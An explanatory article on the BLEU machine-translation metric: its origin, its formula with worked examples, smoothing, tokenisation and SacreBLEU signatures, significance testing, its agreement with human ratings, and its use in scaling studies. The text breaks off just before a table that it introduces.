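# BLEU as a metric for machine translation: its known limits and its use in scaling studies

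## What is BLEU for, and what is a scaling study?

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is an automatic score for the quality of machine translation. A program compares a system's output with a human translation of the same text, counts the short word sequences that appear in both, and turns the counts into a number from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1 in some papers). Researchers at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center introduced BLEU in 2001 and 2002 so that developers could test a translation system without asking people to read its output.

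Other researchers later began using BLEU in scaling studies. People who train neural networks often run these studies, in which they build a series of networks, each larger than the last or trained on more text, and measure how performance changes across the series. When the networks translate, the measure may be a BLEU score.

Before BLEU, developers had to rely on people to judge how well a system translated. In *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni wrote that human judges weigh many subtle aspects of a translation, but that they are expensive and slow, and their judgments of one system can't be reused for the next. An evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to weed out bad ideas. Results were also hard to compare. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote that rating committees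 changed, test texts differed and criteria were vague, so nobody could say whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point one.

IBM built BLEU on the idea that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human translation, the better it is. Scoring a system this way requires a collection of good human translations and a numerical measure of closeness. The team adapted word error rate, a speech recognition measure that compares a system's output with the one correct transcript. A sentence has many correct translations, so BLEU allows for several human versions that differ in word choice and order. Translators write these once, and every later evaluation takes seconds. The team meant BLEU to stand in for human judges when developers needed quick or frequent results, but Papineni still called collective human judgement the gold standard. Developers could soon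 download a scoring utility from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as Doddington (2002) noted.

The human translation in such a comparison is called the *reference*. Software splits both texts into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens. For example, the reference might be "The committee will meet again on Tuesday." and the machine output "The committee meets again on Tuesday." Counting the full stop, the output has seven tokens, and six of them occur in the reference. It has four 4-grams, and only the last ("again on Tuesday" plus the full stop) occurs there. BLEU combines the shares of matching n-grams for n from 1 to 4 and lowers the result if the output is too short. Papineni reasoned that single-word matches reflect whether the meaning came across, and that longer matches reflect whether the sentence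 reads well.

A *segment* is the unit that a system translates and a judge rates, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Segment-level evaluation rates the translation of a single segment, while system-level evaluation rates a system over a whole test set. BLEU was designed for system-level evaluation, and it adds up the matches over all sentences before computing the score.

### How people rate translations

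The oldest human ratings score a translation on *adequacy*, how well it keeps the meaning of the original, and *fluency*, how grammatical and natural it is. When the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began as a workshop in 2006, its judges rated both on five-point scales. WMT has since become the field's main testing ground. The organisers release a test set, research teams and companies submit translations of it, and people rate the results. In a companion task, teams submit metrics, and the organisers check how well each one predicts the human ratings.

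WMT has changed its rating method several times. From 2008 to 2016, judges ranked several outputs against one another. In 2017 the organisers made *direct assessment* the official method, in which a judge gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. Direct assessment is cheap and doesn't require special training, but Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave reason to doubt its results in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They hired professional translators to re-rate leading systems from WMT's 2020 contest, along with several human translations, using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) protocol.

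An MQM rater marks each error in the text and labels it with a category, such as accuracy or terminology, and a severity. Scores are calculated from these marks. In the version used by Freitag and colleagues, a major error carries a penalty of 5 points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. A segment's score is the average over its raters, and a system's score is the average over its segments. The MQM ratings produced a very different ranking from WMT's earlier crowd ratings. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers had placed one of the human translations last of nine, while the professional MQM raters placed it second of ten, behind only another human translation.

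MQM needs trained specialists, and *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it can make a segment about ten times as expensive to rate as direct assessment does. As a result, fewer language pairs have MQM scores. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a paper on Google's entries to WMT, counts seven in WMT's data, compared with nearly 50 that have direct assessment scores. Kocmi and colleagues proposed a compromise, *error span annotation* (ESA), in which the rater marks each error as major or minor, without a category, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In one of their examples, the German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data into a computer. The rater marked the verb and gave the translation 70. They also compared ESA and a fresh round of MQM with WMT's own MQM ratings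 of 13 translations, one of them human. Both methods ordered 94.9% of the pairs of translations the same way as WMT's ratings, so ESA saved time without making the ranking worse.

For 2026, WMT adopted a contrastive form of ESA, in which the rater sees three translations of the same text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive ESA* that this cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and brought different raters' scores somewhat closer together.

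Even so, human ratings are noisy. In Kocmi and colleagues' experiment, the new MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's raters had marked 3.37 in the same translations. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. A metric cannot agree with people much better than people agree with one another, unless averaging many ratings removes the noise first.

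IBM's idea also depends on the human reference being at least as good as the machine output, and some recent ratings contradict this. In the 2021 study, professionals rated every human translation above every machine system's. But on English–Japanese texts from WMT's 2025 contest, Zouhar and colleagues' raters, who saw three versions on the screen, gave the professional human translation 81.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.2. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) likewise found machine systems ahead of the human reference on accuracy. An output that is better than its reference must differ from it, and BLEU lowers the score for that difference.

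### What it means for a metric to agree with people

A metric like BLEU is a prediction: given this output, people would rate it about so highly. To test the prediction, researchers take a group of systems, obtain a metric score x and a human score y for each, and compute a correlation. The traditional one is Pearson's r:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

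Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the systems. The value is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line. A high r means that human scores tend to rise linearly with BLEU. It does not mean that a BLEU score of 30 equals a human score of 30, since the two scales are different.

The result depends heavily on which systems are in the group, as these invented scores show:

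| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 81 |
| B | 31 | 83 |
| C | 32 | 80 |
| D | 33 | 82 |
| E | 10 | 40 |

For A to D alone, r is exactly 0, so BLEU doesn't help in choosing among them. E is so poor that almost any metric would detect it, yet including it raises r to 0.99. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) credits Mathur and colleagues with demonstrating this sensitivity to outliers in 2020. Many researchers have since preferred *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. In the example, BLEU orders three of the six pairs among A to D correctly, which is no better than chance, and seven of the ten pairs when E is included.

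Agreement also depends on whether a metric is scoring whole systems or single segments. Errors on single segments partly cancel when a researcher averages over a test set, so a metric can rank systems well but score individual sentences poorly. Errors that always favour the same kind of system do not cancel, however large the test set. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT's 2026 contest, including those for spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that works on parts of words. At system level, spBLEU's agreement was 0.885, not far below the best entry's 0.924. At segment level, where agreement was measured differently, spBLEU scored 0.566 and the same entry scored 0.736.

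### Predicting text and translating it

A *language model* is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its builders begin with *pretraining*: they run the model over a very large body of general text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of success is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

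$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{the tokens before it})$$

Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, 1.39, is the loss. A model that split its probability evenly among four tokens at every step, with the correct token always among them, would have the same loss. Lower is better, and a loss of zero would require a probability of 1 for every correct token.

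*Finetuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, such as sentences paired with their translations. Researchers can also train a translation model on such pairs from the start. The loss then covers only the tokens of the reference translation, and the source sentence is part of the context.

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's performance to the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. With invented constants, a law for loss and parameter count N might read L = 2 + 100/N^0.25. A model with 100 million parameters would then have a loss of 3, one with 1.6 billion a loss of 2.5, and one with 25.6 billion a loss of 2.25. Each sixteenfold increase in parameters halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 2, which is above zero because no model can predict every next word.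 Such formulas are useful because a laboratory can fit one to small models and estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it.

Pretraining loss is related to translation quality but doesn't measure it directly. It is an average over all kinds of text, of which translation may be a tiny part. Each prediction is also scored with the correct preceding tokens in place, whereas a model that is translating continues from its own output, where one wrong word can lead to more errors. And because the loss is computed from probabilities rather than from the words the model writes, a small change in loss can change what a translation says. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the correct word is "Friday", and a model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.4 and "Monday" 0.6. If it always writes the more likely word, it names the wrong day. A slightly better model with the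 two probabilities reversed names the right one, but the loss on that token falls only from 0.92 to 0.51, a difference that almost disappears in the average over a long text.

Researchers who care about translation therefore have a reason to measure the output itself, and BLEU lets them do so for dozens of models at almost no cost. They plot BLEU against model size, data or computation, and it usually rises. The larger models may be translating better, but they may also be matching the wording of one reference translation more often, which people might not count as an improvement. A rising BLEU curve alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

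## How is a BLEU score calculated?

BLEU can be calculated by hand for a short invented example. The example has no capitals or punctuation because programs differ in how they treat them.

- Reference: the committee approved the new budget on friday
- Output: the committee approved the new budget friday

### Counting the matches

The program lists every n-gram in the output for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and checks which of them occur in the reference. The share that does is the *precision*. All seven single words of the output are in the reference. Of its six 2-grams, only "budget friday" is missing from the reference, because the system left out "on". One 3-gram and one 4-gram are missing for the same reason.

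| n | n-grams in the output | Found in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 |

Plain precision can give a bad translation a high score. The IBM team's 2002 paper introducing BLEU gives the example of an output that consists of the word "the" seven times. One reference is "The cat is on the mat." Since "the" occurs in it, all seven words match and the single-word precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore *clips* the counts, so that an n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the clipped precision, which the team called *modified precision*, is 2/7. Clipping changes nothing in the committee example because both texts contain "the" twice.

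Clipping makes little difference in practice. In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) removed parts of BLEU one at a time and compared the resulting rankings of WMT systems with human rankings. The average correlation was 0.7955 both with and without clipping. They also tuned a translation system to maximise BLEU without clipping, expecting it to overproduce common words, but it did only slightly worse than one tuned on ordinary BLEU. They attributed this to the longer n-grams, because few of those in a string of repeated words match the reference.

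A test set has many sentences. The program finds the clipped matches sentence by sentence and then adds them up, so the modified precision for length n is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_g \min\big(O_i(g),\, R_i(g)\big)}{\sum_i \sum_g O_i(g)}$$

Here i runs over the sentences and g over the different n-grams in output sentence i. $O_i(g)$ is the number of times g occurs in that sentence, and $R_i(g)$ is the number of times it occurs in the reference for the same sentence.

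### Averaging the precisions

BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. In the example, the product is 1 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.5, and its fourth root is 0.841.

BLEU uses a geometric mean because precision falls steeply as n grows. *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025), a report on a speech translation system, gives precisions of 0.596, 0.275, 0.136 and 0.086 for n = 1 to 4. Their ordinary average is 0.273, and more than half of that comes from single words. A 10% improvement in single-word precision would raise this average seven times as much as a 10% improvement in 4-gram precision. The geometric mean is 0.209, and a 10% improvement in any of the four precisions would raise it by 2.4%.

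Longer n-grams also make the score depend on where an error falls. A wrong word in the middle of a long sentence stops one word, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams from matching, while a wrong last word affects only one of each. If the system had dropped "friday" instead of "on", every n-gram left in the output would match and the geometric mean would be 1, even though the translation would no longer include the day.

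### The brevity penalty

Precision alone favours short outputs. The fragment "the committee approved the" has a perfect precision for every n. The usual remedy is *recall*, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. IBM avoided it because the team expected several references for each sentence. One translator may write "approved", another "passed" and a third "adopted". A good translation uses one of these verbs, and an output that recalled all three would be a bad one. Papineni and colleagues considered matching up the alternatives across references but judged this too complicated. They checked the length instead, with a factor that Papineni likened to a cheating detector:

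$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

BP is the *brevity penalty*, c is the number of tokens in the whole output, and r is the number in the whole reference. An output 10% shorter than the reference keeps 89.5% of its score, and an output half as long keeps 36.8%. An overlong output needs no separate penalty because its extra tokens already lower the precisions.

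The complete formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \ln p_n\right)$$

N is the longest n-gram length, normally 4, and $w_n$ is the weight of each length, normally 1/4. With equal weights, the exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean. In the example, c is 7 and r is 8, so the penalty is exp(1 − 8/7) = 0.867, and BLEU is 0.867 × 0.841 = 0.729, or 72.9 on a 100-point scale. The output that lacks "friday" would get 86.7. The formula has not changed since 2002, and *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a study of multilingual test sets, gives the same one.

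IBM's objection to recall is weaker today because most test sets have only one reference, as Post noted in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018). When Song and colleagues replaced precision with recall and dropped the brevity penalty, agreement with human rankings of single sentences rose from 0.212 to 0.239 (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For whole systems, none of their recall versions beat ordinary BLEU on average, though the differences were tiny.

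### Zeros and smoothing

Because BLEU multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose the output had been "on friday the committee passed the new budget", which is a good translation. Seven of its eight words, four of its seven 2-grams and one of its six 3-grams match the reference, but none of its five 4-grams do. So it scores 0, the same as an output that has no words in common with the reference.

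*Smoothing* adjusts the counts so that a missing match doesn't wipe out the others. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven methods. Three of them give very different scores to the sentence about Friday:

| Smoothing | What happens to the counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 |
| Floor | 0 matches become 0.1 | 20.2 |
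| Exponential | The first 0 becomes 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on | 30.2 |
| Add-one | For n above 1, matches and total both rise by 1 | 40.2 |

*ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004) introduced add-one smoothing. Exponential smoothing comes from NIST's official scoring script and is the default in sacrebleu, Post's scoring program. In sacrebleu's *bleu.py*, an output with no matches at all scores 0 even with smoothing. An output of fewer than four words has no 4-grams to smooth, so sacrebleu also offers an option, recommended for single sentences, that averages only over the n-gram lengths the output contains.

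Any smoothing is better than none for judging single sentences. Chen and Cherry tested whether BLEU ranked pairs of translations into English the same way people did. Agreement, where 0 is chance, was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. The choice of smoothing hardly ever matters on a whole test set, because some sentence almost always contains a matching 4-gram.

### Why the corpus score is not an average

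Researchers normally report *corpus BLEU*, one score for a whole test set, which adds up the counts from all the sentences before calculating the precisions and the penalty. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a paper on metrics for interpreting, makes the common mistake of describing it as the average of the sentence scores. Suppose a test set consists of the two outputs discussed so far, both with the same reference. They score 72.9 and 0, and the average is 36.4. Adding up the counts gives precisions of 14/15, 9/13, 5/11 and 3/9. With 15 output tokens against 16 reference tokens, the penalty is 0.936 and the corpus score is 52.3. The second output's zero doesn't make the corpus score zero because the first output has three matching 4-grams.

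Sentence length matters too. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, show this for a single precision. If sentence i has $m_i$ matches among $w_i$ n-grams, and w is the total number of n-grams, then

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{w} \cdot \frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

Each sentence thus counts in proportion to its length. If all 5 words match in one output and 18 of 45 match in another, the pooled precision is 23/50, or 46%, while the average of the two precisions is 70%. The gap can be large in practice. The speech translation system whose precisions were given earlier had a corpus BLEU of 20.9, but an average of 16.6 when its developers scored each recording separately.

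Cavalin and colleagues argue that researchers should switch to averaging sentence scores. On data from WMT's 2023 contest, averaged sentence scores had a correlation of 0.776 with MQM ratings, against 0.425 for corpus BLEU. The size of that difference is doubtful. They also calculated corpus BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set, and the average of those scores should be close to the score for the full set. Yet the mean score over all systems was 0.43 for the resamples and 0.29 for the full sets, which suggests an error in the calculation. Chen and Cherry made a similar comparison, weighting each sentence by its reference length, and found a much smaller gain. For translation into English, the correlation rose from 0.720 to about 0.76, and the rank correlation did not change.

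Because the brevity penalty compares only the total lengths of the output and the reference, a system can make up for a translation that is too short with another that is too long. *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that could skip whole sentences and left out 8–10% of its input without a statistically significant loss of BLEU. Chiang and colleagues also trained one Arabic–English system for news, one for blogs and one for both. Each specialist beat the mixed system on its own kind of text, but on the combined test set the mixed system scored a point higher than the two specialists together, because its news translations were long enough to offset blog translations that were too short. They proposed counting each output sentence only up to the length of its reference, so that extra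 words in one sentence could not offset missing words in another. With this stricter penalty, BLEU fell sharply when the first system skipped sentences.

### Several references

If a test set has several references, an n-gram can match any of them, and the program clips its count at the most times it appears in any single reference. For example, the output "on friday the committee approved the new budget" scores 76.5 against the original reference, because moving "on friday" to the front breaks several n-grams. With a second reference, "on friday the committee passed the new budget", the score rises to 94.6. The start of the output matches the new reference and the rest matches the old one, so only one 4-gram, "friday the committee approved", is in neither.

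Extra references also raise the scores of real systems. Post scored the same output from one English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

When the references differ in length, r depends on which one is used for each sentence. Papineni and colleagues took the reference closest in length to each output sentence and added up these lengths to get r. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, a 12-word output incurs no penalty. Chiang and colleagues pointed out that, under this rule, shortening an output can remove its penalty. With references of 8 and 12 words, an 11-word output is compared with the longer one and loses 9% of its score, while a 9-word output is compared with the shorter one and loses nothing. The version from the US standards institute, NIST, always uses the shortest reference, which is more lenient towards short outputs.

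### How long should the n-grams be?

The IBM team varied the n-gram length and compared the scores with human ratings of French–English and Spanish–English translations. As Papineni had reasoned, short n-grams predicted adequacy better and long ones predicted fluency better. Single words were the best predictor of adequacy. Papineni and colleagues concluded that developers should use longer n-grams as systems improved. The evidence was thin because the team compared only six French–English and five Spanish–English systems, including one human translator in each group.

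Lin and Och found a similar pattern in eight Chinese–English systems from 2003. They calculated smoothed BLEU with different maximum lengths and correlated it with both kinds of rating:

| Longest n-gram | Correlation with adequacy | Correlation with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

As the maximum n-gram length increases, BLEU's correlation with adequacy falls steadily, while its correlation with fluency peaks at 4 and 5. Lin and Och also tested how highly each version of BLEU ranked human translations. They mixed the references with about a thousand machine translations of the same sentence and ranked them all by BLEU. On average, the references ranked 363rd when BLEU used only single words, 237th with n-grams up to 4, and 235th with n-grams up to 6, the best result. The difference between 4 and 6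 was within the margin of error.

A maximum n-gram length of four is therefore reasonable, but other choices can work as well. In Song and colleagues' tests, BLEU with only single words and 2-grams agreed with human judgments slightly better than standard BLEU on single sentences (0.230 against 0.212) and about equally well on whole systems (0.799 against 0.796). Standard BLEU gives more weight to fluency, since three of its four precisions depend on word order.

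## When can two BLEU scores be compared?

Two BLEU scores can be compared only if both systems translated the same text and the same program scored both translations with the same settings. The formula doesn't specify several of those settings, and papers often don't report them.

The same system can get very different BLEU scores on different test sets. In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Koehn (2004) divided 30,000 sentences into 100 blocks of 300 and scored one Spanish–English system on each block. The scores ranged from 21 to 37. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and style, so some blocks were much easier than others. When Koehn drew each sample of 300 from across the whole text, the range shrank to 27–31.

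Two test sets can also share a name. Post pointed out that WMT's 2014 English–German set has one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004, and that many researchers don't say which they used. The number of references also affects the score. NIST's Arabic–English and Chinese–English sets had four references per sentence, and systems scored in the high 40s on them, which made people think translation from those languages was better than it was.

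### Tokenisation and letter case

The score also depends on how the program splits the text into tokens. Suppose a system outputs "on friday the committee approved a state-of-the-art plan", and the reference is identical except that its last word is "scheme". If the tokeniser keeps "state-of-the-art" whole, the output has eight tokens and scores 84.1. If the tokeniser splits it at the hyphens, the output has 14 tokens and scores 91.9, because the extra tokens all match the reference.

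Post measured such effects on one system's entries to WMT's 2017 contest, changing only the processing of the output and the reference. These are three of the twelve language pairs:

| Processing | German–English | English–Russian | English–Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser from Moses, a translation toolkit | 31.2 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| The same, with compound words split | 31.7 | 33.3 | 18.7 |
| WMT's own tokeniser | 33.0 | 32.0 | 19.9 |
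| WMT's own tokeniser, ignoring capitals | 34.2 | 32.8 | 20.4 |

In case-sensitive scoring, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 1.0 point across the twelve language pairs and reached 1.8 for German–English. Many papers report smaller improvements. No fixed correction can convert one kind of score into another, because WMT's tokeniser raises the German–English score and lowers the English–Russian one.

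Mistakes can distort BLEU scores more. Older systems often replaced rare words with a placeholder to keep their vocabulary small. When Post did this to both the output and the reference, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4, because placeholders match each other even when they replace different words.

### Reading a SacreBLEU signature

Post's remedy was to stop researchers from preparing the reference themselves. With SacreBLEU, the user supplies the output as ordinary text. The program fetches the reference for a standard test set, tokenises both texts and prints the score with a *signature*, a short string that records the settings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give this one for BLEU:

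`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|v:2.3.1`

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | There is one reference for each segment |
| case:mixed | "Friday" and "friday" count as different words |
| eff:no | The score uses all four n-gram lengths, even for very short outputs |
| tok:13a | The program used WMT's standard tokeniser |
| smooth:exp | Exponential smoothing replaces any zero counts |
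| v:2.3.1 | The version of SacreBLEU |

In 2018 the signature included the test set and the language pair, but the current default signature includes neither. Two scores with identical signatures may therefore come from different texts, so a paper has to name its test set as well as give the signature.

### Languages that need another tokeniser

The 13a tokeniser relies mainly on spaces and punctuation. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so 13a may treat a whole clause as one token, which matches only if the reference has exactly the same clause. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with 13a and 14.5 with a tokeniser that splits the text into words. Korean uses spaces but attaches particles to nouns, so one wrong particle would spoil the match for the noun too.

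SacreBLEU splits Chinese into single characters and uses dictionary-based analysers for Japanese and Korean. It can't detect the language, so it uses 13a unless the user specifies the language. The units also differ between languages. A Chinese 4-gram is four characters, which may be only two words, while an English 4-gram is four words.

Writing a tokeniser for every language would be slow. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) proposed spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that counts pieces of words. It uses a tokeniser called SentencePiece, which learned a vocabulary of 256,000 pieces from text in 101 languages. SentencePiece treats a sentence as a string of characters, so it doesn't need spaces between words.

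The developers then checked whether spBLEU ranked translations in the same order as ordinary BLEU. The rank correlation was 0.99 for French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, with special tokenisers for the last two, but only 0.41 for Tamil. They also compared systems translating from English into Pashto, Russian and Chinese. The same system scored highest on both metrics for each language, although people preferred a different one for Chinese.

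An spBLEU score isn't interchangeable with a BLEU score, and there is more than one version of spBLEU, because SacreBLEU offers one tokeniser trained for 101 languages and a later one trained for 200. *Toucan* (2024), a study of African languages, found that spBLEU covered only 23 of the 43 languages in its test set, and it trained a new tokeniser on more than 1,000 sources of text.

Even with a shared tokeniser, a BLEU score of 30 in one target language doesn't mean the same as 30 in another. In a language where words take many endings, one wrong letter in an ending makes BLEU count the whole word as a mismatch, so a translation may score lower than an equally good one into English.

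### What researchers do in practice

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, checked 769 papers that compared translation systems and were published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these papers, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation.

Before 2015, papers seldom copied scores from earlier work to compare with their own. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% did, and not all of them used SacreBLEU. These comparisons can mislead because text processing alone can change a BLEU score considerably. When Marie and colleagues tokenised a Chinese–English translation more aggressively and standardised its punctuation, its score rose from 36.6 to 39.5.

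Statistical tests became rarer over the same period. In 2011, the peak year, 65% of papers tested whether their differences could be due to chance, and the share fell sharply after 2016. Copying scores contributes to this decline, because a test requires the other system's translations, not just its score.

In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of papers credited a new method with an improvement even though the compared systems had used different data. Differences in data can change the score more than the method does. Marie and colleagues trained English–German systems that differed only in the longest sentence allowed in the training data. The system scored 30.9 BLEU with a limit of 120 tokens and 26.6 with a limit of 60. Of the papers from those two years, 38 (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, didn't use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that had used different data.

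### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose the scores are comparable and one system is ahead by a point. Another sample of sentences might have reversed the order. The textbook margin of error applies to averages, and BLEU isn't an average of sentence scores, so Koehn proposed *bootstrap resampling*:

1. Draw 300 sentences at random from a test set of 300, returning each one after drawing it. Some sentences will come up twice or more and others not at all.
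2. Calculate BLEU on this new set.
3. Repeat 1,000 times, sort the scores, and discard the top 25 and the bottom 25. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

Koehn tried this on 100 small test sets. In 97 of them, the interval contained the system's score on all 30,000 sentences.

To compare two systems, the program scores both on each resampled set and counts how often each one scores higher. If one scores higher at least 95% of the time, researchers call the difference statistically significant. This *paired* test is more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals, because a hard sample lowers both scores. Koehn compared a Spanish–English and a Danish–English system on versions of the same text. Their scores were 2.0 points apart on the full set. With 300 sentences, the Spanish system was significantly better in 65 of 100 trials.

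SacreBLEU can run both this test and *approximate randomisation*, which randomly swaps the two systems' translations of individual sentences and checks how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) follows good current practice by printing its SacreBLEU signatures and running a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples.

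Researchers have customarily treated a gap of 0.5 BLEU between two systems as large enough to be significant. Among systems in WMT's 2024 contest, however, a gap had to reach 0.89 to 0.97, depending on the language pair, to have an 80% chance of being significant in a bootstrap test.

However, a rule about the size of the difference can't replace the significance test. Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of a Japanese–English translation with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell by 6.8 points, but the difference wasn't significant. About 37% of resampled sets leave out that sentence, and without it the two versions are identical.

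A trivial gain can also be significant if the test set is large enough. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, showed that adding sentences to a test set makes a difference more significant while its size stays about the same. The bootstrap also accounts only for variation from the choice of test sentences. Retraining the same model from a different random start would change its score too, and a test on a single run ignores this. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on translation research, calls it "laughably easy" to get a significant result with the bootstrap.

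### Would people agree?

A significance test on BLEU shows whether a gap in BLEU is likely to recur, and people may still prefer the other system. Kocmi and colleagues studied this with 6,530 pairs of systems that people had rated for Microsoft, covering 94 languages. They grouped the pairs by the size of the BLEU gap, calculated how often people preferred the system with the higher score, and fitted a smooth curve to the results:

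| BLEU gap | People prefer the higher-scoring system |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 55% |
| 0.78 | 60% |
| 1.06 | 65% |
| 1.39 | 70% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

The old threshold of half a point is thus little better than chance. A gap of 0.89 to 0.97, which would probably pass a bootstrap test, corresponds to agreement of 60–65%. Agreement never reached 90%, even for gaps of 6 points. The fitted values are approximate, and in the unsmoothed data agreement reached 80% only at a gap of about 3.5 points.

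A 2-point difference in BLEU does not reliably mean that human ratings of two systems will differ, though researchers often assume it is enough. *Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) examined human ratings from WMT's contests of 2019 to 2022. The ratings differed significantly in only 56% of cases when two systems were 2 points apart, 70% when they were 5 points apart and 91% when they were 10 points apart. These percentages overstate how often people agreed with BLEU, because they include cases in which people preferred the system with the lower score. The paper suggests that the belief in 2 points may come from Koehn's finding that 300 sentences give the right answer when the true gap is at least 2 or 3 points. But Koehn defined the right answer as the BLEU ranking on the larger test set and used no human ratings.

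The BLEU gap needed for an 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings depends on the language. Lo and colleagues found it was 8.0 points for translation into English, but 3.6 for a group of twelve other languages, including German, Czech and Russian.

Whether two BLEU scores can be compared depends heavily on how the systems are related. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, a 2-point difference matched human preference about 90% of the time when a new version of a system was compared with its own baseline, but only about 55% of the time when the systems came from different teams. Two versions of one system tend to word things similarly, so a change in overlap with the reference translation is more likely to reflect a change in quality. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that nobody should use BLEU to compare unrelated systems.

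### Curves built from several sources

BLEU scores on a scaling curve are safest to compare when one team trains all the models in the same way and scores them with the same settings. Such models resemble successive versions of one system, for which BLEU is most reliable, although very few of the systems in Kocmi and colleagues' data were large language models.

A curve assembled from several papers loses the advantage of a shared scoring setup. Suppose one paper reports BLEU scores of 30.4 and 31.2 for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, and another reports 33.0 for a model with 4 billion. The second doubling seems to bring a larger gain than the first, but a different tokeniser could explain the jump. Post obtained both 31.2 and 33.0 for one German–English translation by changing the tokeniser. If the translations are available, anyone can rescore them all with one program. Otherwise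 it is better to draw a separate line for each paper, since a shared setting shifts all the points on a line by roughly the same amount and leaves its direction intact.

Language pairs also need separate lines. A higher line for French than for Tamil doesn't necessarily mean that the model translates better into French. An average over pairs is usable only if every point includes the same pairs, because adding a low-scoring language would lower the curve even if no translation got worse. Averaging also gives a one-point gain the same weight in every language, which is inconsistent with Lo and colleagues' thresholds.

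## Where does BLEU disagree with human judges?

BLEU measures shared wording, while people judge a translation largely by its meaning, so BLEU scores and human judgments can differ even for a short sentence. The table below scores five outputs against the reference "the committee approved the new budget on friday". All the sentences are invented. Every output has eight words, like the reference, so the brevity penalty never applies.

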